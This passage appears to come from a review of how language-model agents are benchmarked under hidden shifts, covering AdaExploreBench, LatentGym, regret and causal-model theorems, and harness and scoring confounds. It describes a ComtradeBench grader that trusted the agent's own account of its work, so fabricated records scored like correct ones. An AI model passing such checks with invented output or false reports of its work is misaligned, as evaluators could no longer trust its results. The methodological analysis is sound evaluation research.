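GPT-6 Sol missed a reversal in the production task even though it had the evidence. After the change, it made two probes that differed only in the output trend. With the higher trend, the payoff for overtime rose from −0.08 to 0.12 and the payoff for resequencing fell from 0.67 to 0.51, so a higher trend now called for stronger intervention. In the next batch, it earned −0.33 by moving an order when resequencing was best. In its final report, it named the right three fields but still gave the old direction for the output trend.

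Wang and colleagues attribute such errors to agents holding on to what they learned earlier in the episode, but prior knowledge may also be a cause. The designers gave each field its ordinary direction first, so a reversal often contradicts common sense and the agent has to overrule its prior knowledge, as in NewtonBench. Three people rated 40 of the episodes, and 94.2% of their ratings of the replacements were favourable, compared with 77.5% for the reversals. Starting some episodes with the unusual direction would help separate the two explanations.

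An agent can detect a change most directly by repeating an old probe and checking whether the payoffs have changed. Because probes carry no penalty, it could do this before every batch and catch the change before losing any payoff. Most of the stronger models recognized the change better in episodes where they repeated more probes. However, the prompt instructs agents to avoid redundant probes and gives repeating the same case as an example. Some agents may have missed the change partly because they followed this instruction.

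Language models can adjust much faster when there is only one alternative. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026), the correct responses were reversed without warning. Accuracy fell to nearly 0% in both people and models, then recovered after a single error. One error was enough because it showed that the other set of responses now applied, whereas a bad payoff in AdaExploreBench leaves many possible new rules.

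In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) tested agents' ability to notice a rule change separately from their ability to work out the new rule. The agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had to discover which objects activate a machine, and the prompt did not warn them that the activation rule would change partway through. In one version, a second model checked whether a rule that had worked had stopped working and, if so, prompted the agent to investigate. This helped agents abandon the old rule, but 94% of the gain in accuracy came from giving them a structured plan for exploring and testing.

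## A series of tasks with one hidden regularity

In AdaExploreBench, agents lose points by relying on outdated evidence. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests for the opposite mistake, ignoring evidence that still holds. It uses series of related tasks, usually ten, that share one hidden regularity, a parameter that stays fixed for the whole series. The agent can read the record of every earlier task, but its weights don't change during the series, so any improvement has to come from using that record.

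In one series, the agent has to guess a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the target is higher or lower. Every target in the series is either 137 or 793, but the agent isn't told this. In the first task, it can't do much better than binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess and takes nine turns on average. Once the agent knows the two possible targets, it needs only one or two turns. A correct guess on turn $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$, and an agent that doesn't find the target within 30 turns earns nothing. Binary search earns about 0.82 per task on average, and an agent that knows the two targets earns about 0.97.

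### Five parts that vary independently

Each series combines a game, a regularity, a prompt, a type of feedback and a length, and a tester can change each one independently. Besides number guessing, the games are Mastermind, Wordle, Hangman, word ladders, a search for the button with the highest reward among five, and the secretary problem, in which values appear one at a time and the agent must accept the highest without returning to earlier ones. The regularity might be that every Hangman word ends in "able", or that the same button is always best.

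The prompt can omit the regularity, hint that there may be a pattern, or give what Mittal and colleagues call full information, which usually names only the kind of rule. In number guessing, for example, the agent is told that all targets come from a set of three numbers, but not which three. The standard feedback after each task is only whether the agent succeeded, while richer feedback also includes the right answer.

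In number guessing, a larger visible range makes each task harder on its own, and a larger hidden set makes the regularity harder to identify. Both affect how many turns an agent saves by knowing the regularity. With two targets in a range of 1,000, knowing the set cuts the average from 9 turns to 1.5. With ten targets in a range of 100, it cuts the average only from 5.8 to 2.9, and the agent needs more tasks to discover the set. If an agent's score stays flat, the designers can therefore check whether the agent had much to gain.

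### Results under the three prompts

Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) on five series per combination of settings. The table gives the total reward for some individual series. The maximum is about 10, or 5 for the word ladders. They published these series as examples of failure, so the figures don't show how common such failures are.

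| Model and game | No information | Vague hint | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, number guessing | 8.42 | 8.36 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, number guessing | 8.38 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, secretary problem | – | 5.93 | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, word ladders | – | 4.85 | 2.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, five buttons | – | 6.65 | 4.31 |

In *adaptation neglect*, one of the three types of failure they describe, the agent treats each task as if it were the first. The targets in the number-guessing series were 592, 781 and 926, and all three had appeared by the end of the third task. An agent could then have finished the other seven tasks in 13 turns by guessing 781 first and, if that was wrong, the correct target second. GPT-4o used 56 turns because it kept starting a new binary search. Each turn takes only 0.02 off the total, so the extra turns lowered it by just 0.86. A high total in this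 game is therefore weak evidence that an agent noticed the regularity.

Mittal and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring a pattern nobody mentioned may seem reasonable. But an agent loses little by trying an old target, because a guess of 592 splits the range almost as well as a guess of 500. The agent also has a stated reason to look for shortcuts, unlike the agents in Ye's tool test, because its prompt includes a request to use as few turns as possible. The vague hint didn't help GPT-4o in this series either.

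*Adaptation breakdown* means that the agent looks for a pattern, and may find one, but doesn't use it reliably. In a series with a range of 365 to 10,365, Gemini observed before the last task that all the earlier targets had been between 1,461 and 2,278. It still opened with the midpoint, 5,365, as before, and took 13 turns. In another series, it abandoned binary search because of a mistaken theory about the pattern and counted up one number at a time from about 5,000. It ran out of turns before reaching the target, 5,900.

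In the third type, *adaptation miscalibration*, an agent does worse with more information. In GPT-4o's secretary series, the best value came one place later in each successive task. With full information, GPT-4o often accepted a value too early. In the word ladders, where a player changes one letter at a time, Gemini's prompt included the fact that every puzzle had a solution through the same "hub" word. While looking for this word, Gemini proposed moves that broke the one-letter rule.

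Claude's result with the buttons is less clear. The best button alternated between red and purple, but the full-information prompt stated only that the best colour changed in a predictable pattern. In the series with the vague hint, Claude happened to choose purple correctly in the second task. In the series with full information, it chose wrongly in the second, fourth and sixth tasks, and the feedback didn't reveal the right button. It had therefore seen red win three times but had never seen purple win. Some of the 2.34-point difference may come from bad luck in the second task rather than from the prompt.

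### The exchange experiment

A low score late in a series could mean that the agent gathered too little evidence early on or that it made poor use of what it had. To separate the two, Mittal and colleagues let one agent, A, play the first $K$ of $N$ tasks. A second agent, B, then inherits the full record and plays the rest. If $r_i$ is the reward in task $i$, the result is

$$R_{\text{tail}}(A \to B) = \sum_{i=K+1}^{N} r_i .$$

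Changing the first player while keeping the second fixed measures how well the agents gather evidence. Changing the second while keeping the first fixed measures how well they use it. With a reference agent $C$ in the fixed role, B's advantages over A are

$$\text{ExploreGain}_C = R_{\text{tail}}(B \to C) - R_{\text{tail}}(A \to C),$$

$$\text{ExploitGain}_C = R_{\text{tail}}(C \to B) - R_{\text{tail}}(C \to A).$$

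The following table is an illustration with invented numbers, for ten number-guessing tasks with the exchange after the fourth.

| First four tasks | Reward if A plays the last six | Reward if B plays the last six |
|---|---|---|
| A plays | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| B plays | 5.1 | 5.7 |

A scores 0.2 higher with B's evidence than with its own, and B scores 0.4 higher with its own evidence than with A's. When both use A's evidence, B scores 0.4 higher than A, and when both use B's, it scores 0.6 higher. B leads by 0.8 when each uses its own evidence, but there is no single way to divide this lead between gathering evidence and using it, because good evidence helps an agent more if the agent can use it. Mittal and colleagues therefore report each comparison with both reference agents.

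They used this method to compare two trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One was trained to maximize total reward over a series of ten tasks, and the other was trained on single tasks. The table gives the series-trained agent's advantage as a percentage of the other agent's reward, across exchanges after two, four, six and eight tasks and both choices of reference agent.

| Game | Gathering evidence (%) | Using evidence (%) |
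|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 0.7 to 17.4 | 13.0 to 30.1 |
| Hangman | 20.2 to 61.6 | 5.8 to 33.8 |
| Secretary problem | 8.6 to 39.9 | 12.1 to 32.7 |
| Word ladder | −1.6 to 0.7 | 1.4 to 3.7 |

In all eight number-guessing comparisons, the advantage in using evidence was larger than the advantage in gathering it. In Hangman, the advantage in gathering evidence was larger whenever the exchange came after the fourth task or later. The rules of the games may explain part of this difference. An agent that runs out of guesses in Hangman never sees the whole word, so a better player leaves a more complete record.

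The two measures don't fully isolate the skills. An agent that is better at the game will earn more in the later tasks even if the record is useless, and this counts as better use of evidence. The measure of gathering has a similar problem, which appears when the untrained Qwen3-8B replaces the agent trained on single tasks. After an exchange at the second number-guessing task, the untrained model's later reward was 70.1% higher with the series-trained agent's record than with its own. The same change of record raised the series-trained agent's reward by only 3.2%. If the benefit came from knowing earlier targets, the agent better able to use that knowledge should have gained more. The untrained model may instead have copied the good play in the record.

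*Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) uses the best possible exploitation as its standard, so its measure of exploration doesn't depend on a second agent's skill. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) also tests exploration and exploitation separately. It found language models useful for proposing options to try when there are many meaningful ones, but weaker at exploiting what they had learned, especially in larger tasks. The GPT-5 models did best at exploitation.

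### Regularities and games that were not in training

On the regularities they had practised, the series-trained agents earned an average of 39% more than agents trained on single tasks. But they also played 2,560 games per training step, compared with 256 for the single-task agents, so the extra practice may explain some of the lead. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave both kinds of training the same number of attempts. Training across repeated attempts still raised success rates by 11 percentage points on a box-pushing puzzle, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site.

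Mittal and colleagues then tested their agents on regularities that were not in the training series. Because the training conditions are known, as with the simulated robots, this tests generalisation more directly than a score difference between two regimes does. In number guessing, for instance, the agents trained on sets of two or three targets and on a 1,000-number stretch inside a moving range, and were then tested on a fixed stretch of 100 numbers. In a second test, the agents trained on three games and then played a fourth. The table gives the average total reward over ten tasks.

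| Game | New regularity: untrained | New regularity: single-task training | New regularity: series training | New game: untrained | New game: series training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 2.82 | 4.03 | 6.11 | 2.97 | 3.57 |
| Mastermind | 3.46 | 3.48 | 4.29 | – | – |
| Hangman | 5.54 | 5.90 | 6.84 | 4.68 | 5.65 |
| Word ladder | 7.42 | 9.25 | 9.35 | 4.58 | 5.15 |
| Secretary problem | 4.33 | 4.43 | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4.84 |
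| Wordle | 2.13 | 3.07 | 5.07 | – | – |

With new regularities, series training beat single-task training by 26% on average, but it did no better in the secretary problem. The paper's appendices are inconsistent about which regularity was new in that game. In both versions the best value always comes last, so an agent that noticed this could have scored 10.

These totals combine general skill at the game with improvement during the series. To separate the two, we can calculate the first-task reward from the published final rewards and percentage gains. In number guessing with the new regularity, the series-trained agent rose from about 0.48 in the first task to 0.59 in the last, which is consistent with adaptation, while the agent trained on single tasks fell from 0.43 to 0.39. In Wordle, the agent trained on single tasks began ahead of the series-trained agent, at 0.55 against 0.47, but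 ended behind it, at 0.26 against 0.57. It had never practised with a long record of earlier games, so the length of the record may have hurt it more than any failure to notice the regularity. Testing on series of unrelated tasks would help separate these explanations.

The evidence from new games is weaker. Series training raised the total by 14% on average, but in number guessing the agent's reward fell from about 0.35 to 0.32 over the series. It did better than the untrained model mainly because that model's reward fell further, from 0.33 to 0.18. In Hangman, the trained agent's advantage was largest in the first task, before it could have learned anything from the series. The test also didn't compare it with an agent trained on single tasks, so any practice at text games might have produced the same gains.

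In number guessing, plain binary search, which learns nothing from one task to the next, would earn about 8.2 over ten tasks. The series-trained agent earned 6.11 with the new regularity and 3.57 when the game itself was new. It improved on a small model that was bad at the game, but it remained well below binary search.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include the comparison missing from LatentGym's new-game test. They trained models on five games, including Hangman and blackjack, and tested them on two others, Mastermind and a maze. Their 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched GPT-5.2, and their method clearly outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning. But their agents try the same task three times, so an agent that has found the way through a maze can follow it again. In LatentGym, an agent has to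 infer what different tasks have in common.

Mittal and colleagues also varied the feedback during training, using regularities the agents had practised. Agents that saw the right answer after every training task earned 8.94 when they also saw it in the test, but 8.43 when they didn't. Agents trained without the answers earned 9.04 with them in the test and 8.90 without them. The 0.46-point difference between the two groups when tested without the answers is almost three standard errors, while the 0.10-point difference with them is within the noise.

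## What a difference between regimes shows, and what it does not

The tests described so far change very different things, from the friction in a robot's joints to a customer's temper. This table compares the main tests. The last column shows what the testers know about the agent's earlier experience of the conditions.

| Test | What varies | What stays fixed | Control | Score | Prior exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
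| Simulated machines (Packer and colleagues) | Physical constants | Goal, controls, network | Same algorithms trained and tested in each regime | Success rate | Known |
| Melting Pot (Leibo and colleagues) | Co-players' strategy | Map, rules, trained agents | Exploiter and random play | Focal players' average reward | Training known, novelty of co-players' behaviour unknown |
| NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues) | Form of a physical law | Area of physics, method of measurement | None under the ordinary law | Symbolic accuracy | Assumed: ordinary law familiar, altered law new |
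| Difficult customers (Shim and colleagues) | Customer's behaviour | Database, tools, policy, correct final state | Cooperative customer | Share of cooperative success rate kept | Unknown, except for one model's fine-tuning |
| Tool groups (Ye) | Which group works | Kind of request, tool inputs, history before the split | Branch without a change | Target share, set-shifting accuracy, task completion | Unknown |
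| AdaExploreBench (Wang and colleagues) | Rule that sets payoffs | Actions, available fields, rule family | Episodes without a change | Calibrated accuracy | Unknown |
| LatentGym (Mittal and colleagues) | Regularity in a series, information in the prompt | Game and its rules | Untrained and single-task agents | Total reward | Known for the added training only |

A difference in score can support the claim that a particular change lowers a particular agent's score in the scenarios tested, if there are enough scenarios and nothing else changed. But in the Concordia contest, several things changed at once between the public and final scenarios.

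Concluding that the agent failed to adapt requires further conditions. The best action must differ between the regimes, and the agent must be able to find out which regime it is in early enough to act on it. The agent also needs a reason to respond, which the agents in Ye's test may have lacked because failed calls carried no penalty. The intended change must have happened, and a simulated customer told to be frustrated may not act that way. Finally, the agent must score well enough under the original conditions for a drop to be measurable.

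A small difference also does not show that the agent adapted. If a non-adaptive baseline gains or loses as much as the agent between regimes, the regimes themselves can explain the difference. Whether the agent has generalised to something new is a separate question that depends on the last column of the table.

### A better agent that looks less robust

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 1 in regime 1 and 0 in regime 2, and action B gives 0.6 in both. Regime 1 occurs with probability 0.8, and nothing reveals the regime before the agent chooses. For comparison, the table includes an agent that knows the regime.

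| Policy | Regime 1 | Regime 2 | Average at 0.8 and 0.2 | Drop | Average at 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Always B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Knows the regime | 1 | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.80 |

An agent that always chooses A earns a third more than one that always chooses B, but it shows the largest possible drop between regimes, while the other shows none. Someone who judged the agents by this drop would pick the worse one. The drop isn't a failure to adapt either, because no agent could adapt without evidence about the regime.

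Even the agent that knows the regime has a drop of 0.4, because the best possible result in regime 2 is 0.6. This makes it look less robust than an agent that always does the same thing, even though it responds perfectly.

The last column shows another problem. Testers often run the same number of episodes in each regime, which gives both a weight of one half. B then beats A on the average as well as on the drop. A does better on average only if regime 1 has a probability above 0.6, so a tester who reports an average needs to explain where the weights come from. If regime 2 stands for a rare disaster, a user may still prefer B to avoid bad outcomes, but that preference has nothing to do with the agent's ability to adapt.

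Before running a test, its designers can ask how much adaptation could be worth. Let $J(\pi,\theta)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ when the hidden parameter is $\theta$. The room for adaptation is

$$G = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{evidence}}} \mathbb{E}_\theta\, J(\pi,\theta) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{fixed}}} \mathbb{E}_\theta\, J(\pi,\theta),$$

where the policies in $\Pi_{\text{evidence}}$ can use what the agent observes about $\theta$ and those in $\Pi_{\text{fixed}}$ ignore it. In the two-action task, $G$ is 0. If the agent could learn the regime at no cost, $G$ would be 0.92 − 0.80 = 0.12. If learning it cost 0.15, a sensible agent would not bother, and a tester who counted probes might mistake this for a lack of curiosity.

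Testers can rarely compute $G$ exactly, but they can use a reference policy and a good fixed rule to set an upper limit on it. In LatentGym's number guessing with two targets, for example, learning the regularity can improve on binary search by at most about 0.15 per task.

### Why two regimes are too few

Running 600 matched pairs instead of 60 gives a more precise estimate of the difference between the same two parameter values, but no information about a third value. A vehicle that slows to 20 km/h whenever its wheels slip would do well on dry asphalt and on ice, but it would also slow to 20 km/h on a wet road where 60 km/h is safe. With only two regimes, an agent just has to tell one from the other, and the experiment with reversed responses showed that a single error can be enough for that.

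Both regimes also usually come from the same simulator, and an agent can learn patterns specific to that simulator, as Shim and colleagues' small model may have done. Hidden parameters can interact too, as the customers' traits did, so changing them one at a time may miss their combined effect. Ten parameters with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and a tester who starts from one reference scenario and changes one parameter at a time covers 11 of them.

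In *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a review of systems in which several agents learn, Hu, Hady and colleagues (2025) point out that a benchmark with many tasks can still provide weak evidence if its designers don't control the shifts or specify how agents may adapt. They consider a small family of environments more informative if it varies one assumption systematically and holds the others fixed.

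### What low regret under every shift would imply

A much stronger conclusion is possible for agents that are robust enough. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent with low regret across a sufficiently large class of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. *Regret* is the gap between the expected payoff of the agent's policy and that of the best policy under the same conditions. A *causal model* consists of a graph showing which variables influence which, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

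A causal model contains more than correlations. A doctor may know how often a disease and a symptom occur together without knowing which causes the other. On an ordinary ward, knowing the correlation may be enough for a diagnosis. On a ward where every patient has taken a drug that suppresses the symptom, the direction of causation matters. If the disease causes the symptom, a patient without the symptom may well have the disease, but if the symptom causes the disease, suppressing the symptom also protects the patient.

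The shifts in the theorem are *local interventions*, which change the value of a variable by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the other variables. Setting a variable to a constant is one example, and adding 2 to it is another. A *mixture* applies one of several such interventions at random, with known probabilities. Let $\pi_\sigma$ be the agent's policy under mixture $\sigma$, $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best policy under it, and $U$ the payoff. Suppose that for every mixture

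$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta .$$

Someone who knows the payoff function and the agent's policy under every mixture can then work out a causal model $P'$ that is close to the true one, $P$:

$$\left|P'(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i) - P(v_i \mid \mathrm{pa}_i)\right| \le \gamma(\delta),$$

where $v_i$ is a value of one variable and $\mathrm{pa}_i$ are the values of its direct causes. The error limit $\gamma(\delta)$ is zero when $\delta = 0$ and grows in proportion to $\delta$ while $\delta$ is small. An agent with no regret at all reveals the exact graph and probabilities of everything that influences the payoff. With some regret, weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. The theorem holds for almost all environments, with exceptions such as one in which a variable affects only the spread of the payoff and never its average.

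The two-action task is small enough to show how the recovery works. An observer knows the payoffs but not the probability $r$ of regime 1. The observer tells the agent that with probability $q$ chance will pick the regime as usual, and that otherwise the regime will be 2. Action A now has an expected payoff of $qr$, so the best policy is A if $qr > 0.6$ and B if $qr < 0.6$. The observer gradually raises $q$ and sees the agent switch from B to A at $q = 0.75$. Therefore

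$$r = \frac{0.6}{0.75} = 0.8 .$$

An agent with regret of up to 0.03 may switch anywhere between $qr = 0.57$ and $qr = 0.63$, so the observer's estimate of $r$ will lie between about 0.76 and 0.84. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, describes the theorem's proof as this switch-point trick repeated.

A typical benchmark would run only regimes 1 and 2. An agent that knew which regime it was in would choose A in regime 1 and B in regime 2, whatever it believed about $r$. Its record would be perfect in both regimes but would contain no information about $r$.

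Benchmarks fall short of the theorem's conditions in other ways too. The theorem requires low regret under all mixtures of interventions on all the relevant variables, while a benchmark covers a few values of one or two parameters. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, define a robustly capable agent as one whose policy is optimal under every shift, and note that the set of conditions available for training is usually much smaller. The recovery also requires unlimited exact queries to the policy, as *Math for AI safety* notes, whereas a tester has a limited number of noisy runs.

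A small drop between regimes also doesn't mean that regret is low. An agent that always chooses B has no drop, but its regret in regime 1 is 0.4. Measuring regret requires a reference policy for each regime, which few benchmarks with language models have.

In the theorem, the agent knows which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt chose this setting because it is easier than one with unknown shifts, so any knowledge it requires is also necessary in the harder setting. But when the shift is unknown, low regret may be impossible. In the two-action task, an agent without information about the regime can limit its regret to 0.24 in either regime by choosing A at random 40% of the time, and no policy has a lower limit. The theorem therefore gives no usefully accurate result for such an agent, even if it follows the best available policy.

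The proof also assumes that the best policy depends on the environment, which excludes tasks where the same behaviour is always best. It further assumes that the agent's decision doesn't change the part of the environment that determines its payoff. This second assumption holds for a doctor making a diagnosis, but not for a negotiation or a tool that alters a database. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could work without it, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents that affect their environment. They also show how to apply it to step-by-step tasks with hidden state, which are closer to the tests in the table.

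Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. If an agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible for every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, its policy determines each transition probability $P$ with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

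For $P = 0.5$, $n = 50$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the limit is about 0.11. This theorem covers only fully observed environments with fixed dynamics, so it excludes hidden parameters and shifts. Richens and colleagues also show that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Success on a wide range of goals therefore can't replace a test under shifts.

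Their experiment suggests that requiring low regret everywhere may be stricter than necessary. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely on some goals, but the model recovered from its policy still had a low average error, which shrank as the agent learned to handle longer goals. It is unknown whether this holds for tests with hidden parameters.

A failed test is no clearer evidence about an agent's knowledge than a passed one. An agent without an accurate model must do badly under some shift, but it can pass if the benchmark does not include that shift. An agent with an accurate model can fail because it plans badly. Even where the theorem applies, it establishes only that the policy contains the information in a causal model, not that the agent represents that model internally or uses it to plan.

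### Rankings that change with the regime

In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) tested five language models in a game on a square grid. The agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door, but it sees only the 25 cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. Some tiles follow hidden rules. The conditions shift every 25 steps, the agent jumps to another place every 50 steps, and its actions become less reliable after 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of 50 episodes that each model won at each grid size.

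| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro came first on the small and large grids but third on the middle one. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka attribute such changes to how well each model's strategy suits the conditions, but chance could plausibly explain them too. If the episodes are independent, the 14-point gap between the two Gemini models on the middle grid is about one and a half standard errors, and the 2-point gap on the small grid is a single episode. The ranking is unstable either way, but only a real effect of strategy would recur in a new set of episodes.

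The grid size also changes how many shifts an agent faces. On the small grid, the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 43 steps per win, so many wins came before the first jump at step 50. On the large grid, they averaged between 42 and 85 steps per win. A lower score on the large grid reflects both longer routes and more shifts.

Other experiments varied the strength of one disturbance with all the others turned off. More disturbance sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every episode when it jumped to another place every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps let it explore without walking. A regime that looks harder could plausibly be easier for this reason, but each win rate comes from only five episodes, so one more win would raise it by 20 percentage points.

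Comparing only successful runs can undo the benefit of giving every agent the same scenarios, because the analysis may keep a different subset for each agent. GPT-5 mini's wins took the fewest steps at every grid size, and Pezeshkpour and Hruschka interpret this as a more efficient strategy. But on the middle grid it won only 11 episodes, against 21 for Gemini 3 Flash. If those 11 had the easiest maps, that alone would make its step count low.

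### Scores with no room to differ

Rabanser and colleagues found a ceiling effect on two of their three measures of robustness, with most of their 15 models scoring close to the maximum. One of the two covers tool faults, which they injected with a probability of 20%, and the other covers changes to the environment, such as different field names and date formats. The third measure, which covers rephrased instructions, still separated the models clearly.

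A ratio near 1 shows that those particular faults and format changes made little difference. Rabanser and colleagues caution that these are only a subset of what agents meet in practice. A new date format also leaves the right action unchanged, so an agent has to read it correctly but doesn't have to revise its strategy. The agent's history may matter too. The reliability study ran whole tasks in the altered format, so its agents, unlike those in *Experience Rot*, had no out-of-date calls to copy.

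Capping the ratio at 1 also creates a small bias. If a change has no effect and the ratio varies around 1 by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the reported value averages about 0.96, because the cap lowers every value above 1 to 1. When most models are near the cap, differences of this size could come from the limited number of tasks and runs.

### Who built the environment

Testers often choose the files and records that an agent will have for a task, and this choice can affect the score as much as a hidden parameter does. Hua and Lian (2026) measured this effect in *WorkWorlds* with material from a real pharmaceutical company. Two experts wrote eight tasks based on events at the company. In one condition, the agent had everything that the relevant employee could see, which was 775 files for some positions. In the other, it had only the materials that one of the experts had picked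 for the task, with a median of nine. The tasks, agents and scoring criteria stayed the same.

Over 192 runs, three agents met 68.0% of the criteria with the full set of files and 76.7% with the experts' selection. The difference is 8.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 15.6. The interval is wide because the 1,728 scored criteria come from only eight tasks, all at one company.

Most of the difference seems to come from searching. The agents read the necessary evidence for 72.8% of the criteria with the full set and 90.4% with the experts' selection. When they had read it, they met 84.2% of the criteria with the full set and 82.7% with the selection. Hua and Lian calculated that the gap would have disappeared if the agents had found the evidence equally often in both conditions. This calculation is only descriptive, since the criteria for which an agent finds the evidence may also be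 the easier ones. In one task, the agents found the evidence equally often in both conditions, but the share of criteria they met was 13.0 percentage points lower with the selection, perhaps because the experts had left out records that explained the evidence.

The choice of materials also changed the gap between the agents' scores. Claude Opus 5 led Grok 4.6 by 14.2 points with the full set and by 7.7 with the selection. A benchmark that supplies the right files doesn't test some of the skills on which these two agents differ.

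Switching from one expert's selection to the other's changed the pass rate on a task by an average of 6.6 points. It is unclear how much of this change came from the experts' choices. The average ignores the direction of each difference, so chance alone makes it positive, and each selection had only six runs per task. If the scored criteria were independent and had the same chance of success, chance would produce an average difference of about 6.5 points. The actual effect of chance could be higher or lower, because criteria within a run are related and some nearly always come out the same way. In three of the eight tasks, the experts picked the same materials, but the pass rates still differed by at least 1.2 points. Repeated runs with the same selection would show how much of the 6.6 points is due to chance.

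### Who makes the decisions

A language-model agent works inside other software that calls the tools, handles errors and submits the result. If this software makes the decisions that a shift is supposed to test, the score reflects the software. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case in ComtradeBench, where an agent must collect pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and totals, and submit the rest. In the original version, the software retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and assembled the submission. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a fixed script with no language model scored 96.8.

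The scoring program had a separate fault. It checked the form of the submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never compared the submitted records with the true ones. An invented set of records scored 0.987, the same as the correct set.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the software and the scoring separately on one task, with seven models and five seeds. The new score, F1, is 1 if the submitted records are exactly the right ones and 0 if none are right. The table shows results for four of the seven models.

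| Model | Software decides, old score | Software decides, F1 | Model decides, old score | Model decides, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.902 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.768 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.614 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.523 | 0.000 |

When the software made the decisions, all seven models submitted identical data on every seed, so better scoring could not separate them. If the testers had compared a regime with few faults to one with many, every model would probably have looked equally robust because they shared the same retry loop. When the models made the decisions, Llama still got about half marks under the old score, even though all its records were wrong.

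Zhang and colleagues argue that a score can be attributed to the model only if the software leaves it the decisions that the benchmark claims to measure, the model varies its choices, and those choices lead to different results. In one version, the model only had to decide whether to retry or skip after a fault. It never skipped in 120 episodes, so the test could not measure how well models make that decision, however many episodes it had.

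Giving the model every decision also makes its score depend on clerical work. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records when the software handled the submission, but it submitted nothing usable when it had to write them all out itself. Its score of zero is therefore weak evidence about how it copes with faults.

Another of their experiments shows why every comparison of regimes should include a fixed rule. They limited the number of requests and, in one regime only, tightened the limit partway through. All three models they tested scored lower in that regime. But a rule that always retries, with no language model, lost 0.096, more than any of the models lost. The tighter limit alone can therefore explain the whole drop, and if anything the models' decisions made it smaller.

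A record of the agent's actions can show whether it adapted when the score alone cannot. GPT-4o's results on the duplicates task were mostly either perfect or zero. In 30 further runs, its requests failed because it had asked for page 0. It tried a different page number in all 14 runs it solved and in none of the 16 it failed. The 14 solved runs meet the definition of adaptation because the agent changed its behaviour after an error and got a better result.

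Scores also varied with the choice of agent software on τ-bench, where Zhang and colleagues ran three models with each of the four versions that the benchmark includes. The same model's score varied by up to 0.267 between versions, and the models' ranking changed. With 15 tasks per combination of model and version and one attempt at each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

### What a report should contain

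Hu and colleagues propose that evaluations specify the original condition, the new condition, the assumption that changes between them, the adaptation allowed and the measure of success. For tests with hidden parameters, a usable report needs at least the following:

- every parameter value tested, how often each occurs, and anything else that changed along with it
- what the agent could learn about the parameter, when it could learn it and at what cost
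- what the prompt included about the objective and about possible changes, and whether the agent could only use its history or also received further training
- the score in each regime as well as the difference, with an interval that allows for scenarios that share a task, a map or a history
- the scores of a non-adaptive baseline in the same regimes and, where possible, of a reference policy
- the agent's actions before and after it received evidence of the change
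- which decisions the surrounding software makes, who chose the materials, and what score a deliberately wrong result receives
- what the testers know about the agent's earlier exposure to each regime, including that they know nothing

Most of these checks cost little, because a fixed rule and a deliberately wrong submission need no language model and the agent's actions are usually already in the logs. A second set of environments by another expert costs much more. Hua and Lian spent roughly $18,000 on eight tasks, about $13,000 of it on experts, so a small benchmark may reasonably omit the second set if its developers disclose in the report that a single person chose the materials.
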